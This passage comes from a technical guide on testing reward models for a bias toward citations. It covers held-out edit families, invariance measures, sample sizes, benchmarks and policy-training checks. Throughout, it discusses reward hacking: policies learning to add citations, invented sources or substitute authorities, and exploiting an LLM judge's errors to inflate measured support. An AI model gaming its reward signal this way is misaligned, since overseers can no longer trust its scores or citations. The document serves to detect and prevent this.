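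transfer = (original bonus − bonus with the family held out) / (original bonus − bonus with the family included).

Suppose the original reward model adds 0.8 to a response's score for naming a source in the sentence. Training on such mentions lowers this to 0.1, while training only on bracketed references lowers it to 0.5. The transfer is the ratio of the two reductions, 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. A value near zero would be evidence that the robustness does not extend beyond the edits used in training. Because one family of edits might be unusually easy, the developer should repeat the test with each family held out in turn.

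A simpler baseline, which needs no training, is a short script that deletes citations before the reward model scores the answer. This makes the score invariant to any citation the script can find, but the script would miss a phrase like "According to Encyclopaedia Britannica". A trained model that is invariant only to bracketed references is therefore little better than the script.

### Formats, subjects, editors and natural pairs

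Within each family, the developer can also hold out particular contexts.

| Held out | Example | Result that counts against robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation format | Train on bracketed references, test on sources named in the sentence | The bonus survives in the new format |
| Subject area | Train on science and general knowledge, test on law and medicine | The bonus survives in the new subjects |
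| Editing model | Make the training and test pairs with different language models | Scores are close only for the first model's edits |
| Natural pairs | Compare unedited answers with similar content but different citations | Scores still rise with the number of citations |

The test's citation formats should include numbered markers with a reference list, authors with years, links, legal cases, and sources named in the sentence. A legal case is often part of the answer, as when someone asks whether courts can strike down laws, so the test should leave such questions out.

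*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding out what a reward model rewards, is a precedent for using two editing models. It used GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite answers for training and GPT-5-mini to rewrite them for evaluation. Both models come from OpenAI and may edit in similar ways, so editing the test answers with another developer's model would be a stricter test.

Natural pairs matter because they have no traces of editing. A developer could find them with the measure Hou and colleagues used to control for content. It removes the inline citations and uses BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words, to estimate how much of one answer is missing from the other. Pairs of similar length with little missing in either direction are close to being citation pairs. Some differences in content will remain, so the developer should compare these pairs with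 equally well-matched pairs whose citations are also similar. SciArena would supply answers with author-year citations, and ResearchQA would supply answers with numbered citations. Hou and colleagues left out uncited answers, so the developer would have to return to the full collections to find them.

Mistakes in assembling the test can produce false results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how LLM judges react to changes in their prompts, describes two faults that every existing check missed. The program rotated through prompt templates in step with whether the answer was correct or incorrect, so the template revealed the label. Responses reused in several pairs also had contradictory labels, so a consistent judge was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

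In a citation test, the format could predict the label if, for example, correct answers always came with footnotes. The developer should assign formats at random and then check that they do not predict the label. If the editing model declines to edit sentences whose grammar depends on the source, those pairs will be missing and the test will contain mostly easy cases, so the developer should also report how many edits failed in each format.

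### Three measures of invariance

For each pair, let d be the score of the cited copy minus the score of the plain one. When both copies have citations, d is the edited copy's score minus the original's. The skew rate, defined earlier, is the share of pairs in which d is above zero. For this test, exact ties should count as half. The second measure is the mean difference, the average of d. The third is

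relative absolute difference = (average of |d|) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Dividing by s makes it possible to compare models whose scores have different scales. Reber and colleagues standardize their effect sizes for this purpose.

The table shows why one measure isn't enough. It assumes 100 pairs and s = 2.5.

| Score differences | Skew rate | Mean difference | Relative absolute difference |
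|---|---|---|---|
| +2 in 50 pairs, −2 in 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| +0.01 in 50 pairs, −0.01 in 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.004 |
| +0.05 in every pair | 100% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| +3 in 10 pairs, −0.1 in 90 | 10% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Citations have a large effect on the first model's scores, even though its skew rate and mean difference make it look unbiased. They raise the score on half of the questions and lower it on the other half. A policy could learn which questions reward a citation. If it starts by citing a source in 20% of its answers and β is 3, it would end up citing in 99% of the answers where a citation earns 2 points and almost none of the others. Its overall citation rate would rise to about 50%.

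The third model has the highest skew rate, but its preference is tiny. The last model rewards citations on average, even though its skew rate alone suggests that it penalizes them.

A real network's output will change slightly with any edit to the text, so the relative absolute difference needs a baseline. The developer can get one by calculating the same measure for harmless edits of about the same length, such as the filler phrases described earlier. A clearly larger value for citations is evidence that the reward model is not invariant to them, even if the skew rate is 50% and the mean difference is zero.

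### How many pairs the test needs

For a skew rate near 50%, the number of pairs needed for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

The developer needs this many pairs for each held-out set, not for the whole test. With 100 pairs, about the number Bharadwaj and colleagues had for each cue, the margin of error is almost ten points.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same question. Suppose each question supplies five pairs and the correlation between their results is 0.5. The developer then needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many pairs, or 1,155 pairs from 231 questions. Adding questions is usually more informative than adding edits of the same answer.

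The margin of error for the mean difference depends on how much d varies. With 385 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is ±0.03. For the first model in the table, whose differences are all +2 or −2, it is ±0.2.

The developer should choose a tolerance in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. Finding no significant difference isn't evidence of invariance, because a small test may miss a real one. The developer can set the tolerance by deciding how much change in the policy is acceptable. With β = 3, a constant bonus of 0.1 would raise a 20% citation rate to about 25%. If that is the most the developer will accept, an interval from −0.02 to 0.06 passes, but one from −0.05 to 0.25 fails even though it includes zero. An interval from 0.15 to 0.25 is direct evidence against robustness.

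### Checking that useful differences survive

Because a model could pass all of these tests by giving every answer the same score, the developer also needs pairs with real errors, such as the Bush and Clinton answers, with the same citation condition for both answers. Subtler errors, such as a slightly wrong figure for a vaccine's effectiveness, make a better test because even a badly damaged model might score the wrong president lower. If accuracy on these pairs is lower than that of the model trained on ordinary pairs, the citation training has made the model worse at detecting errors. After training, the model should also do better on pairs where only the wrong answer has the citation. If it doesn't, the remaining citation bonus is still large enough to outweigh errors.

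If the labels were meant to keep the model sensitive to bad sources, the developer has to test that separately. It helps to subtract false alarms, as *C2-Faith* (2026) does for LLM judges that look for errors in chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors, more than any other judge, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. Once false alarms were subtracted, o4-mini ranked first, although it had detected only 92.0% of the errors. For citations, the developer can measure how far the score falls when a source is replaced with an irrelevant or invented one, then subtract the fall caused by a harmless change of citation style. Hou and colleagues' edits to reference lists lacked this control. If the difference is zero, the model is reacting to unfamiliar-looking references rather than bad sources.

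The reward model can properly judge whether a source supports a claim only when it has the source. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for this situation. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The benchmark has 1,485 preference pairs, with the documents included in each prompt. One of its six subsets tests whether a reward model detects sentence-level citation faults, such as missing or excessive citations.

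Jin and colleagues made the labels by having four commercial language models score each answer for clarity, accuracy and three aspects of its citations. They removed prompts on which the models disagreed and kept pairs whose average scores differed by one to two points on a five-point scale. A graduate-level annotator then labeled 50 pairs from each subset. The annotator's labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 for citations, lower than for any other subset except multi-step reasoning.

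Citations were hard for the 45 reward models tested. The best model overall, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was right on 78.3% of the benchmark but only 68.1% of the citation subset. Self-taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B scored highest on citations, at 76.5%. Many models scored around 60% on that subset, where guessing would give 50%.

Park and colleagues designed their OffsetBias reward model to reduce the biases of an earlier model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. On the citation subset, the earlier model was right 62.3% of the time and the OffsetBias model 57.3%. Each subset has only a few hundred pairs, so the difference could be chance, but developers should look for losses like this. Reber and colleagues measured the same two models with double rewriting and found that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the OffsetBias model may have started to penalize complexity.

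A high score on the citation subset can also be misleading. Its labels favour precise citations over excessive ones, so a reward model that penalized all citations might do well. The developer should work out how often the rule "choose the answer with fewer citations" gives the right label, and expect a useful model to do better. The meaning of a low score depends on the training labels. A fall on this subset is an expected drawback for a model trained with ties for all four operators, since it is supposed to ignore citations, but a failure for a model that is supposed to recognize support.

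RAG-RewardBench, which Jin and colleagues published in Findings of ACL 2025, is still in use. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of language models that present evidence, found two studies that had used it. Hou and colleagues chose Skywork as one of their judges because it ranked top on the benchmark. The published scores come from 2024 models and indicate little about current ones.

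Later work offers other tests. *RAGferee* (Coman, 2025) describes reward models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, trained on about 4,000 comparisons from retrieval settings. On ContextualJudgeBench, another benchmark for judging answers in context, they outperformed general reward models with over 70 billion parameters. This suggests that relevant training examples can matter more than size, though the comparison isn't specific to citations. For long research reports, *ReportLogic* (2026) has preferences from trained human annotators on eight aspects of logical quality, which would be a useful check on LLM labels.

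### Searching for cues nobody listed

All of these tests look for effects the developer has thought of. To find others, RewardExplainer trains a separate language model, the explainer, to describe what a particular reward model rewards.

The explainer is given a question and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes features that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's proposals, then trained it to prefer features that passed to those that failed.

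One of their examples uses a phrase that closely resembles a citation. The prompt gives the statement "FM systems are used for entertainment" and asks what people use for entertainment. When the editing model added "According to the statement" to the answer "FM systems", the score rose from −1.82 to −0.62. Deleting the same phrase from a longer answer lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86. The phrase adds almost no information, since the user supplied the statement. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to include sources named in the sentence among the held-out formats.

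Depending on the reward model, 41% to 48% of the features that the best version of the explainer proposed passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the extra training. Any change in the expected direction, however small, counts as a pass. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the features would pass, so a single pass is weak evidence.

To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 answer pairs for each reward model and kept the features that passed both tests in pairs where the model disagreed with human raters. For RM-Mistral-7B, GPT-5.5 grouped these into six biases:

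- padding
- polished language
- repetition of the user's context
- unrequested extra topics
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

None of them is about citations, but the reward model could still have a citation bias. The search discards a feature when the reward model agrees with the raters, so it would miss any preference for citations that the raters share. The explainer's instructions also name length, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and some of its training examples come from Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, so it may be better at finding those cues than others.

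A developer could check this by training a reward model on votes that favour citations, so that it has a known citation bonus. If the explainer misses that bonus, its failure to find one in the corrected model is weak evidence that none remains. If it finds the bonus, the developer can run it before and after the citation training, without requiring that raters disagree. A feature that passes both tests only after training, such as an appeal to unnamed researchers, would suggest that the model's preference has shifted from citations to a substitute.

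He and colleagues also used their findings to correct the reward models. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they had GPT-4o add each bias to rejected answers. Filtering left 528 to 811 of these pairs per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. They trained a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks that measure susceptibility to surface cues.

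| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | Targeted and ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

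The targeted pairs helped in every row, but ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of each improvement on RewardHackBench. Without that comparison, the targeted pairs would have looked more than twice as effective as they were. The additional gains for Skywork are under half a point, and He and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this table. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose or fell by less than two points.

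### Selection and policy training

Pair tests measure how a reward model's scores change when a response is edited in ways the developer chose. Because a policy makes its own changes during training, the last stage of testing is to optimise a policy against those scores. Reber and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the language model trained with that reward model.

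Developers can begin with best-of-N selection, which takes the least compute. The policy writes 64 candidate answers to each question, and the developer records which one the reward model would select from the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. The share of selected answers with citations may rise with N even if the reward model ignores citations, because cited answers may have better content. As a control, a program can delete the citations from the same candidates and have the reward model score them again. A model that ignores citations should select nearly the same answers both times. If the share of selected answers that originally had citations rises with N in the first test but not in the control, the model still rewards citations.

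Jin and colleagues used best-of-32 selection to check their own benchmark. Across seven reward models, accuracy on its multi-step reasoning subset had an average correlation of 0.80 with how much each model improved answers on two question sets. They didn't run this check for the citation subset, so it's unclear whether its scores predict which model selects well-cited answers.

The next step is to train policies at several optimisation strengths, because a small bonus can go unnoticed when optimisation is weak. The table applies the idealised formula to a policy that starts by citing a source in 20% of its answers.

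| Citation bonus left after training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 38% | 83% |
| +2 on half of the questions, −2 on the rest | 34% | 50% | 50% |

A tolerance of 0.1 that seemed reasonable at β = 3 is too loose at β = 10, so the developer has to choose the tolerance for the strongest optimisation they plan to use. In practice, this means saving the policy at regular intervals and taking several measurements each time.

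| What to track | How to measure it | Result that counts against robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | Count them in every format | A rise or fall that better content doesn't explain |
| Validity | Look up the sources in databases | A growing share of invented sources |
| Support | Compare claims with the source texts | A growing share of claims that the sources don't support |
| Substitutes | Count unnamed authorities, quotations and precise statistics | An increase that doesn't occur in the control run |
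| Accuracy | Compare answers with known facts | A fall compared with the control run |

The control run uses the same starting policy and the original reward model. To check for bias substitution, the developer should repeat both runs with a second starting policy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

A decline in citation validity or support counts against using the reward model without a separate citation reward, but it isn't evidence that a model meant to ignore citations still favours them. If a citation reward is added, accuracy should still be measured separately. *MCite-RL* (2026) trained models that answer questions from images of documents and rewarded them for precise citations. Better citations usually came with more accurate answers, but not always for the three-billion-parameter model.

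Support is measured by an LLM judge, which may have biases. In *Benchmarking Rubric LLMs for Deep-Research Source Attribution*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on whether a cited source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. They argue that developers need to know how capable and how biased a judge is before they trust it as a training signal. The same is true of a judge used for evaluation. If one judge both rewards the policy and evaluates it, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which would raise measured support even if the citations get no better. Evaluating with a different judge and having people check a sample would make this easier to detect.

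If the reward model passes the pair tests but the policy's citations still increase, the policy has probably learned a way of citing that the test sets don't include. The developer can add it to the training pairs, but the next test will then need other citation changes that the reward model was not trained on.
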